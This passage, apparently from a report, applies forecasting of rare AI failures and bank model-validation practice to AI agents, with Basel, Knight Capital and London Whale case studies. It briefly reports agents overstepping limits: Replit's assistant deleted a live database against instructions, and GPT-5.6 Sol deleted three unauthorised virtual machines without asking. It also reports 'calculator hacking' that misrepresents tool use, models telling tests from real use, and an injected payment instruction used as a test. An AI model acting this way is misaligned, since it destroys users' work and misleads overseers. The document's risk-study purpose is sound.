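The transformation assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The logarithms are −6 and −4, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

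Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time.

The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of over 1,000. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors made little absolute difference, but a developer would not know this in advance.

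The test prompts and later prompts also came from the same source, so the study did not examine changes in how people use a model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the forecast may be wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack. It proposes training models so that their highest risk scores follow a more regular pattern. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method, but its simulated deployment was only 2.3 times as large as its test set.

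Another approach is importance sampling, in which evaluators alter the model so that it fails more often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular failure, that failure counts as one thousandth of a failure.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses this approach because even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times when a billion people run agents continuously. According to the paper, the estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original is prone to. Evaluators may then never see that kind of failure, or may see it once and have to give it an enormous weight.

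### Replaying real use

Developers who already have users can test a new model on what those users asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. Another model checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the check on real conversations with the new model to see whether the first check predicted its behaviour correctly.

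Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. When the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, it was right 84% of the time.

The forecast rates were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption mainly when rates changed substantially, which is when forecasts are most useful.

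The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated software differed from the real system. Williams and colleagues estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

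Replaying conversations also makes it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. When asked to distinguish tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified nearly 100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' replies, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the original conversation. A third model did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones.

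OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation of GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if the monitor caught every failure, a type of failure that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur once in 18,000 tasks.

### The Basel traffic light

Banks face a similar problem when they estimate rare trading losses. A 99% value-at-risk model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. If the estimate is $10 million, the bank can expect to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Each such day is called an exception.

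The Basle Committee (now spelled Basel) sets international standards for bank regulation. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) set out how bank supervisors should respond to the number of exceptions. The table shows the chance that a model falls in each zone, depending on how often losses really exceed its estimate.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Accurate model (1%) | Losses exceed it 2% of the time | 3% | 5% |
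|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

An accurate model falls outside the green zone 10.8% of the time, causing a false alarm. A model whose losses exceed the estimate twice as often as they should stays in the green zone 43.9% of the time, so the test misses the fault. A higher cut-off would give fewer false alarms but miss more faults. The Basle Committee therefore chose three zones with different responses.

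In the green zone, the supervisor normally does nothing. In the yellow zone, the bank normally has to hold more capital to absorb losses, unless it can show that its model is sound. The 1996 rules set the required capital at three times the bank's risk estimate, rising to 3.4 times for five exceptions and 3.85 for nine. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty and raises the multiple to four. The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, call the middle zone amber and use multiples from 1.5 to 2, but the largest increase is still one-third.

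The probabilities in the table assume that exceptions on different days are independent. A single sudden change in the market can cause many exceptions, and the Basle Committee allows supervisors to take this into account in extraordinary cases. It also advises them to consider how far each loss exceeded the estimate, because the number of exceptions doesn't show whether the excesses were small or disastrous.

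A company could use the same boundaries for an agent. If it expects no more than 1% of runs to fail, it could check 250 runs, continue after four or fewer failures, restrict the agent's permissions after five to nine, and stop it after ten or more. A busy agent also completes more runs than a bank has trading days in a year. With 1,000 runs, the yellow zone would start at 15 failures under the same method, and an agent that failed 2% of the time would have only about a 10% chance of staying in the green zone. The company should still stop the agent after a single disastrous failure.

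### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The traffic light needs months of data, but an automated system can do ruinous damage within minutes. On 1 August 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong. (The SEC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates US securities markets.)

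Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and did not retest the function.

In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange by installing new code in stages on its router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. Because the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, the staged installation did not test the code with the relevant customer orders.

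When those orders arrived, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer tracked whether the customers' orders had been filled. It made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and short about $3.15 billion of others.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any control that could block orders, and the account's positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount.

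The staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

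The SEC had adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in 2010 to prevent such losses. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if the orders would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have a clearly wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

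A broker can set a pre-trade limit without knowing why or how often a system might fail. If Knight had linked the account's limit to the router, the limit could have stopped the orders even though nobody had foreseen the Power Peg error.

### Releasing an agent in stages

Trading firms often introduce a new strategy gradually, and each of their usual precautions has a counterpart for agents.

| Trading | AI agent | Purpose |
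|---|---|---|
| Paper trading (simulated trades at live prices) | Shadow running (live tasks, but nobody uses the output) | Finds errors before they can do harm |
| A small amount of capital | Few users and narrow permissions | Keeps early failures small |
| Loss limits | Spending and action limits | Caps the damage from any cause |
| Trading halt | A tested stop | Ends a failure quickly |

In shadow running, the insurer's agent could write a repair for every new bug while engineers fixed the bugs as usual. Comparing the agent's repairs with the engineers' would show how the agent handles current work, but not how people would respond to the agent. Paper trading has a similar weakness, because simulated orders don't move prices. In 37 stocks, Knight's real orders made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

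A small release produces evidence slowly. If an agent that will eventually handle 10,000 tasks a day starts with 1% of them, it must run for 30 days without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 0.1%. The company could then move to 1,000 tasks a day, where a failure rate below 0.1% would mean less than one failure a day on average. The first users should resemble later ones, or the 0.1% limit may not apply to the larger release.

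If a customer-service agent can refund at most $200 per order and $5,000 a day in total, it cannot pay out more than $5,000 a day in wrong refunds, however often it fails. The daily limit matters because an agent stuck in a loop could issue thousands of refunds of less than $200 each.

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

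An emergency stop should cut off the agent's access to its tools, and staff should know who may trigger it and when. They should also rehearse stopping the agent partway through a task, such as when a transfer has left one account but not reached the other. Knight's experience is a reason to check that the previous version is safe before restoring it.

Developers can also start with strict safeguards and relax them later. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with cybersecurity safeguards that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. The company expects to reduce the inconvenience to legitimate users as it learns from real use. OpenAI also monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, looking for signs of misaligned behaviour.

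### When to validate again

The company should decide before release what would require a new validation. A change to the model, scaffold, tools or permissions should require one, because the earlier results apply to a different configuration. Small changes count too, as Knight's untested change in 2005 showed. A quick check may be enough for some small changes, but someone other than the person who made the change should decide when it is.

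A change in users or tasks should also prompt a review, even if the agent has not changed. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Checking only when a new model arrives would miss this variation, some of which may be due to changes in the system's instructions.

Other triggers from live use include a failure count that crosses a threshold set in advance, a misbehaviour rate well above the forecast, any serious failure of a kind that testing did not find, and a rise in blocked actions. If an agent that used to attempt one forbidden transfer a week starts attempting twenty a day, blocking them may have prevented any loss, but the agent or its tasks have clearly changed.

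After a failure, the company should test the repaired system on the original incident and on other situations where the same weakness could matter. OpenAI replayed some earlier incidents with new safeguards before it redeployed a long-running agent internally. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

### Actions that nobody can undo or price

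A bank can hold capital against trading losses because they can be measured in money. Knight's loss was enormous, but the firm could calculate it after selling the unwanted shares. If an agent publishes a patient's medical records, no payment can make them private again. A spending limit would not prevent the disclosure, because the agent can publish the records without spending any money.

The same is true of deletion. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 describes a simulation of internal use in which a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, and later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work.

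Companies can make some of these actions reversible. A deletion tool can keep the files for 30 days, an email tool can wait ten minutes before sending, and a coding agent can propose a change without installing it. If an action can't be made reversible, the company can require a person to approve it each time, although approval gives little protection if the reviewer must read hundreds of requests and nearly all are harmless.

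For some actions, such as sending a false report to the police or releasing information that helps someone build a weapon, nobody can say how large a loss to prepare for. The company has to decide whether the agent should be able to take these actions at all.

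## What does independent model validation involve, and how has it failed?

Whoever decides what an automated system may do needs the knowledge to judge it and the authority to refuse. Banks call their arrangements for this model risk management. For 15 years the standard description was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, the number of its Federal Reserve cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), and it is also OCC Bulletin 2011-12. The Federal Reserve and the OCC (2026) replaced it in April 2026, but its main ideas are still the best introduction to how banks check models.

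### Models and the harm they do

The Federal Reserve and OCC define a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has input, processing and reporting components, and validators should examine all three, because a correct estimate in a confusing report can still lead to a bad decision. The inputs can be opinions, as long as the output is a number. If loan officers rate a company's managers from 1 to 5 and a spreadsheet converts the ratings into a chance of default, the spreadsheet is a model. The definition doesn't cover a loan officer's written opinion of the company, but the agencies want banks to control such methods rigorously too.

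Model risk comes from error and from misuse. Error can enter at any point from the choice of theory to the computer code. A bank misuses a model if, for example, it takes a mortgage model based on salaried borrowers and uses it to assess the self-employed. Misuse can also happen without anyone deciding on it, when the market or the customers change and the model stays the same.

Risk also builds up across models. If a bank's mortgage, construction and insurance models all assume that house prices will keep rising, a fall in prices will make all three wrong at once. Separate validations could approve each model without anyone noticing the shared assumption, so the agencies also ask banks to assess model risk in the aggregate.

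### Effective challenge

The 2011 text's guiding principle is effective challenge, which depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the trading desk's profits has poor incentives. One who doesn't understand credit derivatives will miss mistakes in a model that prices them, and one whose objections go to a junior manager may find every mistake without getting any of them fixed.

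Independence matters mainly because it improves incentives. The Federal Reserve and OCC generally want validators to be independent of both a model's developers and its users, but they do not treat separate reporting lines as proof of objectivity. They also accept that developers are sometimes best placed to run certain tests, provided that an independent person critically reviews the work and does additional validation work.

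The agencies suggest judging a validation team's influence by its record of cases where validation led the bank to change a model or its use. This is a more demanding test than checking an organisation chart, but the record is hard to interpret, because a team that has never stopped a model may be weak or may work with very good developers.

A model's users can also challenge it, since they know the business and see the results every day, but they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A trader will look much harder for a mistake in a model that makes a position seem too risky than in one that makes it seem safe.

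### One credit model, from proposal to approval

Suppose a bank wants to approve small-business loans of up to $100,000 automatically, using a model that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. The head of small-business lending owns the model and is accountable for its use and performance. A developer builds it using data on six years of the bank's loans.

The owner first enters the model in the inventory, a bank-wide list of models in use, under development or recently retired. The entry records the model's purpose, inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the model should remain valid. A variant gets a separate entry if it needs separate validation.

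The bank then ranks the model by materiality, meaning how much harm its failure could do. This model will govern $2 billion of lending with little human review, so it ranks high and needs full validation before use. A model that forecasts demand for stationery would need only a brief check. The model's owner has a reason to argue for a low rank, or to claim that a spreadsheet is not a model, so someone else should confirm the ranking.

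The validator first assesses conceptual soundness, meaning the model's design and the evidence behind it. She reads the documentation, compares the method with alternatives and checks whether the data resemble the planned use. She finds that most of the loans went to existing customers, although the bank hopes to attract new ones, and that none of the six years had a severe recession. She also tests sensitivity by making small changes to the inputs. Lowering a company's reported revenue by 1% raises its estimated chance of default from 3% to 9%, because the developer used a sharp cut-off between size groups. The developer replaces the cut-off with a gradual scale.

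Next comes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's estimates with what happened. Backtesting is one form of it. In bank validation, the term means comparing forecasts with real out-of-sample outcomes, as in the Basel traffic light, and not simulating a trading strategy. The validator uses loans from the following year:

| Group | Loans | Defaults predicted | Defaults observed | Excess, in standard deviations |
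|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 92 | 1.4 |
| New customers | 500 | 15 (3%) | 31 | 4.2 |

If defaults are independent, chance could easily explain the excess among existing customers, but not the one among new customers. The model may still rank new customers correctly from safest to riskiest. The Federal Reserve and OCC point out that tests of ranking and tests of absolute accuracy measure different things. Correct ranking would be enough to choose the safest hundred applicants, but not to set an interest rate that covers expected losses.

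The developer offers to double every new customer's estimated chance of default. Doubling may not be enough, because with only 31 defaults in the data, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.8 times the estimate. The agencies warn that an adjustment a bank calls conservative may not be, and that banks should not use a safety margin as an excuse to avoid improving a model.

The validator therefore recommends approval with conditions, and the risk committee records them:

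1. The model may approve loans of up to $100,000 to existing customers. Loan officers must decide on applications from new ones.
2. The software must enforce this restriction.
3. The owner must report missed payments every month, because defaults take too long to appear.
4. If unemployment rises above a set level, the committee will review the model at once, since nobody has tested it in a recession.
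5. Approval lapses after 12 months, or earlier if anyone makes a material change to the model.

Under the 2011 text, a bank may use a model with significant deficiencies only under very tight constraints until it fixes them, and should reject the model if the deficiencies are too severe to fix. If the bank lacks the data for a proper test, it should tell senior management and add other controls.

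Ongoing monitoring begins once the model is in use. Staff check that the input data are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They also compare the model's estimates with a benchmark, such as scores from a credit bureau. A close match is mildly reassuring, but the model and the benchmark may be wrong in the same way.

Validators can also learn from how often loan officers override the model. Suppose officers reject 4% of the loans it approves, but 18% of those to restaurants. If the restaurants they would have rejected default more often, the officers know something that the model leaves out. The agencies treat a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a sign that the model may need rebuilding.

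A year later, the developer proposes a revised version. The bank runs both versions and compares their outputs with the same real outcomes, a procedure called parallel outcomes analysis. If the new version does no better, it needs more work before replacing the old one.

Internal auditors check that the validation took place on time, that the inventory is complete, that the software actually sends new customers to a loan officer, and that the validators have the skill and standing to object. They do not repeat the validators' tests. Auditors who have done some of the validation should not assess the whole framework. The board of directors is responsible for keeping model risk within limits it accepts, although it usually delegates the work to senior management.

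### Models whose workings are hidden

Banks buy many models from vendors that keep the code secret. The Federal Reserve and OCC apply the same principles to these models, though some of the methods differ. The vendor should explain the design and intended use, provide test results and state where the model may be unreliable. The bank still has to validate its own use of the model.

If the bank had bought its credit model from a vendor and the validator could not read the code, she could still have found the sharp cut-off by submitting pairs of invented applicants who differed only slightly in revenue. She could also have compared the scores with the bank's own record of defaults. She could not have learned from these tests how many versions the vendor tried before choosing this one, or whether the vendor's test data had influenced the design. She would have had to ask the vendor and decide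 how far to trust the answer.

The bank also needs a plan for losing the model if the vendor goes out of business or ends the contract. For the same reason, the agencies want the bank to keep as much knowledge of the product in-house as possible. A bank may hire outside validators, but it should agree on a written scope with them and have someone on staff who can understand and evaluate their findings.

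### The British and Canadian versions

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its own principles, SS1/23, in 2023, and they took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles follow the American text on inventories, ranking and independent validation, but the regulator also asks each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The British definition of a model is wider because it includes methods with qualitative outputs.

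Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions issued its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. As in the other two countries, riskier models should be checked more thoroughly.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had many of these safeguards in early 2012. A Model Review Group separate from the traders had to approve new risk models, and the bank limited how much risk each business could take. Within months, it lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Many of the positions belonged to a London trader whom other traders nicknamed the London Whale because his positions were large enough to move prices.

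The positions belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits. A US Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013 that the net size of the derivatives portfolio tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In January, the office's value-at-risk (VaR), its estimated loss on a bad day, pushed the whole bank above its VaR limit.

The traders could have reduced the positions, but the office was already developing a new VaR model that would show a lower figure. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes how the bank raised its firmwide limit because it expected the lower VaR. The bank was counting on the new model's result before the reviewers had approved the model.

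The modeller reported to a trader. On 23 January, the trader told him by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The bank's task force on the losses found some evidence that this pressure led the Model Review Group to hurry its review, and that the group may have been more willing to overlook problems.

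The group relied mainly on the method's theory and on test results from the Chief Investment Office, the business that wanted approval. It never compared the new model's results with those of the old one. According to the consultancy Calleam's summary of the task force's findings, the reviewers thought a comparison was unnecessary because the new model was more sophisticated, so its VaR should be more accurate. Even if the new model was better in theory, a comparison would have shown how much the results changed and given the reviewers a specific difference to explain.

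The reviewers noticed that staff calculated VaR by hand, copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to the next, and called the process "error prone". They still approved the model at the end of January, with an action plan that required the office to automate the calculation. The task force found that nobody checked whether it had done so.

The new model cut the office's VaR by half, from $132 million to $66 million. The bank later found a serious mistake in one of the spreadsheets. To measure how much a default rate had changed, the modeller meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet gave a change of 20% (1 divided by 5) instead of 40% (1 divided by 2.5). Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, every change came out at half its proper size, which made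 the market look less volatile than it was. The mistake may not explain the whole fall in VaR, because the new model also differed from the old one in design.

In May, the bank abandoned the new model and returned to the old one. It also revised its figure for the office's average first-quarter VaR from the $67 million it had reported to investors to $129 million.

### Why the safeguards did not work

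Much of this account comes from the bank. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the task force's investigation an "inside job" and noted that its views on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched Dimon's own conclusions. JPMorgan Chase acknowledged in its *Form 8-K* (2013) that regulators and others might see the facts differently. There is good reason to doubt the task force on how much blame top executives deserved, but its findings about the model review are more credible because they embarrass the bank.

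The Model Review Group was formally independent, but a request from a profitable business affected its pace and perhaps its judgement. Its members were competent enough to see that manual spreadsheets were dangerous, but they lacked either the influence or the will to make the office fix them first. Under the bank's action plan, the model stayed in use if no one acted. If the approval had instead expired automatically unless the office automated the calculation by a fixed date, someone would have had to act to keep using the model.

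Monitoring was also weak, because the employee who ran the model reported to the person who had created it. The spreadsheet error halved the changes and so lowered the reported VaR, which gave the traders no reason to complain. If it had doubled the changes instead, the reported VaR would have risen and the traders would probably have demanded an investigation.

Better validation might not have prevented the loss. The Senate subcommittee found that the Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, so managers had other warnings and did not act on them effectively. VaR also estimates the loss on a single bad day, while the office's losses built up over months, so a correct figure of $132 million would not have led anyone to expect a loss of $6.2 billion. But it would have kept the office under pressure to reduce its positions while they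 were still growing.

The remedies JPMorgan Chase announced in January 2013 mostly concerned incentives and influence. The board's review committee recommended more systematic reports to directors on model approval, more staff with risk expertise in internal audit, and a say for the board's risk committee in hiring or firing the chief risk officer. The bank reclaimed pay from those most directly involved, and the board cut Dimon's annual pay from $23 million to $11.5 million.

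### Does validation reduce losses?

There is little direct evidence on whether validation reduces losses, partly because the question is hard to study. If a validator stops a bad model, nobody can observe the loss the model would have caused. Banks with strong validation may also have more cautious managers, who would have lost less anyway.

The closest evidence that independent validation helps concerns risk management in general. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) rated US banks on the strength and independence of their risk management before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Banks with higher ratings had fewer bad loans during the crisis and less exposure to extreme losses. Independent checking may have helped, but the ratings did not measure model validation separately, and a cautious culture could explain both the strong controls and the smaller losses.

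Approved models can also be wrong in ways that benefit the banks using them. German banks needed a supervisor's approval before using their own models to calculate capital requirements. In a 2016 paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig reported that these models underestimated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Lower estimates let a bank hold less capital, so the banks had a reason not to look for this error. Approval did not remove the bias, although the models might have been worse without validation.

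Bankers complain that validation staff produce long documents to satisfy examiners and that nobody learns much about the model. The London Whale case supports the complaint, because the review ended with a formal approval and a written action plan but missed the error that halved the result. The agencies' emphasis on documentation may encourage the problem. Validators can reply that other people need records to check a model or take it over, and that the agencies ask banks to judge validation by the problems it finds and what managers do about them.

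A separate complaint is that validation requires too many staff. Suppose a bank has 1,200 models and a full validation takes one person eight weeks. Validating every model each year would need about 210 validators who each work 46 weeks a year. If the bank ranked its models by materiality, it could fully validate the top 120 every year and the next 360 every two years, and give the remaining 720 a two-week check every three years. With one more day for each model's annual review, which the 2011 text recommends as a minimum, this would need about 68 validators. This approach depends on the ranking being right, because a serious fault in a low-ranked model could go unnoticed for three years.

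Validation also delays deployment, which is a drawback if the new model is better than the one in use. The 2011 text allows temporary exceptions under which a bank can use a model before validation is complete, subject to deadlines and limits on its use. This is a reasonable compromise if someone enforces the deadline, but otherwise an impatient business can use the exception to avoid validation.

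Banks could measure the benefit of validation better by testing their validators. Much as Zheng planted genuine trading strategies among worthless ones, a bank could plant known errors in copies of its models, give the copies to its validators without warning, and count how many errors they find. The first planted error could be a spreadsheet formula that divides by a sum instead of an average.

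## Do the banks' model rules fit AI agents?

US bank supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026 and left AI agents out of the new version. In November, one of the supervisors told its examiners how to assess agents, but set no requirements for banks. Banks can still apply much of the older practice to agents if they decide exactly what they are approving and which changes end the approval.

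### What the April guidance leaves out

On 17 April, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC bulletin announcing it, *Model Risk Management* (2026), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories.

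Under the new definition of a model, banks don't have to argue over whether a spreadsheet that adds up expenses counts as one. But a simple arithmetic error in a spreadsheet distorted JPMorgan Chase's value-at-risk figures in 2012. The value-at-risk model would still meet the new definition, so its validators should check its arithmetic too.

The agencies exclude generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI from the guidance because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". An agent that pays invoices also fits the guidance's definition of a model poorly, because it produces payments instead of estimates. If the agent uses a conventional statistical model to score payments for fraud, the guidance covers that model but not the agent that acts on the score.

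The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they state that non-compliance with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Banks must still operate safely and obey the law. But a validator who objects to a profitable model can no longer warn colleagues that examiners will criticise the bank for not following the guidance.

Regulators have a reasonable case for waiting, since detailed rules for agents could soon be out of date. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to deal with the risks. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* similarly complains that bankers must now sort out agentic AI for themselves. In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents,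 "in the near future".

In September, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. According to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026), they want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

### What examiners look for

State supervisors published a guide before the OCC did. On 16 September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a resource for examining AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed financial companies, according to its announcement on Targeted News Service. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the guide could affect many banks too small to be the main audience for the April guidance.

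The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new name for AI, adopted after an executive order, and it covers ordinary AI systems. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026), but many probably will, since they can use it to see what examiners may ask. Banks typically comply closely with such guidance even though it isn't legally binding (Schroeder, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, 2026).

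Under the framework, a bank may rank an AI system by the consequences of failure, how much agency people have given it, and how closely people oversee it, instead of by its technical sophistication. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

The April definition covers only methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories, so it would exclude that simple agent. The November approach is better suited to agents, since a system's permissions largely determine the harm it can do. The old order-routing function that ruined Knight Capital was simple software, but it could send orders to an exchange.

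The framework has sixteen components, which range from privacy to internal audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster summarises them in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Some established principles of model risk management may still be useful, but a bank can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks. It may consider how much harm the system could do, how often the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same input, and how far it relies on a vendor's model. Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

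It makes sense for the independence of testing to depend on the stakes, because a tool that drafts meeting notes hardly needs a separate validation team. As with other models, someone other than the owner should decide how high the stakes are. But the framework sets no minimum. Morrison Foerster's summary describes almost everything as something a bank "may" or "could" do, so an examiner has little to cite when a bank hasn't done enough.

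### The case for extending the old principles

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The case is strong because the main principles of the 2011 guidance concern purpose, evidence, limits and authority, none of which depends on a particular kind of mathematics.

Suppose a bank wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches them to orders, looks up the supplier's account and sends payments of up to $5,000. A clerk must approve anything larger. The language model comes from a vendor, and the bank built the scaffold.

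The bank could enter this agent in its inventory, rank it by potential harm, and test it on past invoices by comparing its payments with those the clerks made. It could also restrict what the agent may do and monitor the results. The bank already uses vendors' models whose code it cannot read. The agent would need effective challenge as much as any other model.

Some of this work would be easier than for a credit model, because the bank can learn of mistakes sooner. A borrower may take a year to default, but an unpaid supplier soon complains. If the agent handles 1,000 invoices a day, the bank can gather evidence about common errors within weeks.

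Conceptual soundness is much harder to assess. When a small change in revenue tripled an applicant's estimated chance of default, the validator of the credit model could trace the jump to a cut-off between size groups. Nobody can find a similar cut-off in a language model that makes it misread an invoice. The validator can change the invoice's layout, reorder its items or add a hidden instruction to pay a different account, then see how the agent reacts. These tests show how the agent handles the changes she thought of, but not why, so they are a weaker basis than a known cause for predicting how it will handle others.

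### When validation is soon out of date

A more serious objection is that validation covers a system at one moment, while an agent's model, prompts, tools, data and permissions keep changing. Suppose changes to the payments agent arrive at random, on average once every two weeks, and a full validation takes eight weeks. The chance that nothing changes during the validation is e⁻⁴, or about 2%, so the final report would nearly always describe an outdated version of the agent.

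A bank may not control changes to its agent. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, notes that an update to a vendor's model can alter an agent's conclusions even when the agent has the same information.

Banks can reduce this problem by using a fixed version of the model where the vendor allows it, releasing their own changes in quarterly batches and automating most of the tests. The 2011 guidance also required continuous monitoring rather than relying on a single validation. The objection is therefore a strong argument against using an annual review as the main safeguard, but a weak one against having independent people check the agent.

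Automated tests can still miss a gradual decline. Suppose the bank reruns 2,000 saved invoices after each change and accepts the new version if its accuracy is less than 0.5 percentage points below the previous version's. Ten changes that each lowered accuracy by 0.4 points would all pass, but together they would reduce it from 98% to 94% and triple the number of errors. If the bank compared each version with the one it originally approved, the second change would fail. The bank should also add new invoices regularly, because the saved ones, like any hold-out set, become a less reliable test the more they are reused.

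Some changes happen outside the bank. For example, suppliers may adopt new invoice formats, or criminals may find a new way to imitate suppliers. The bank can't prevent these changes, so it needs live monitoring and limits on what the agent can do.

### Testing an agent's beliefs separately from its actions

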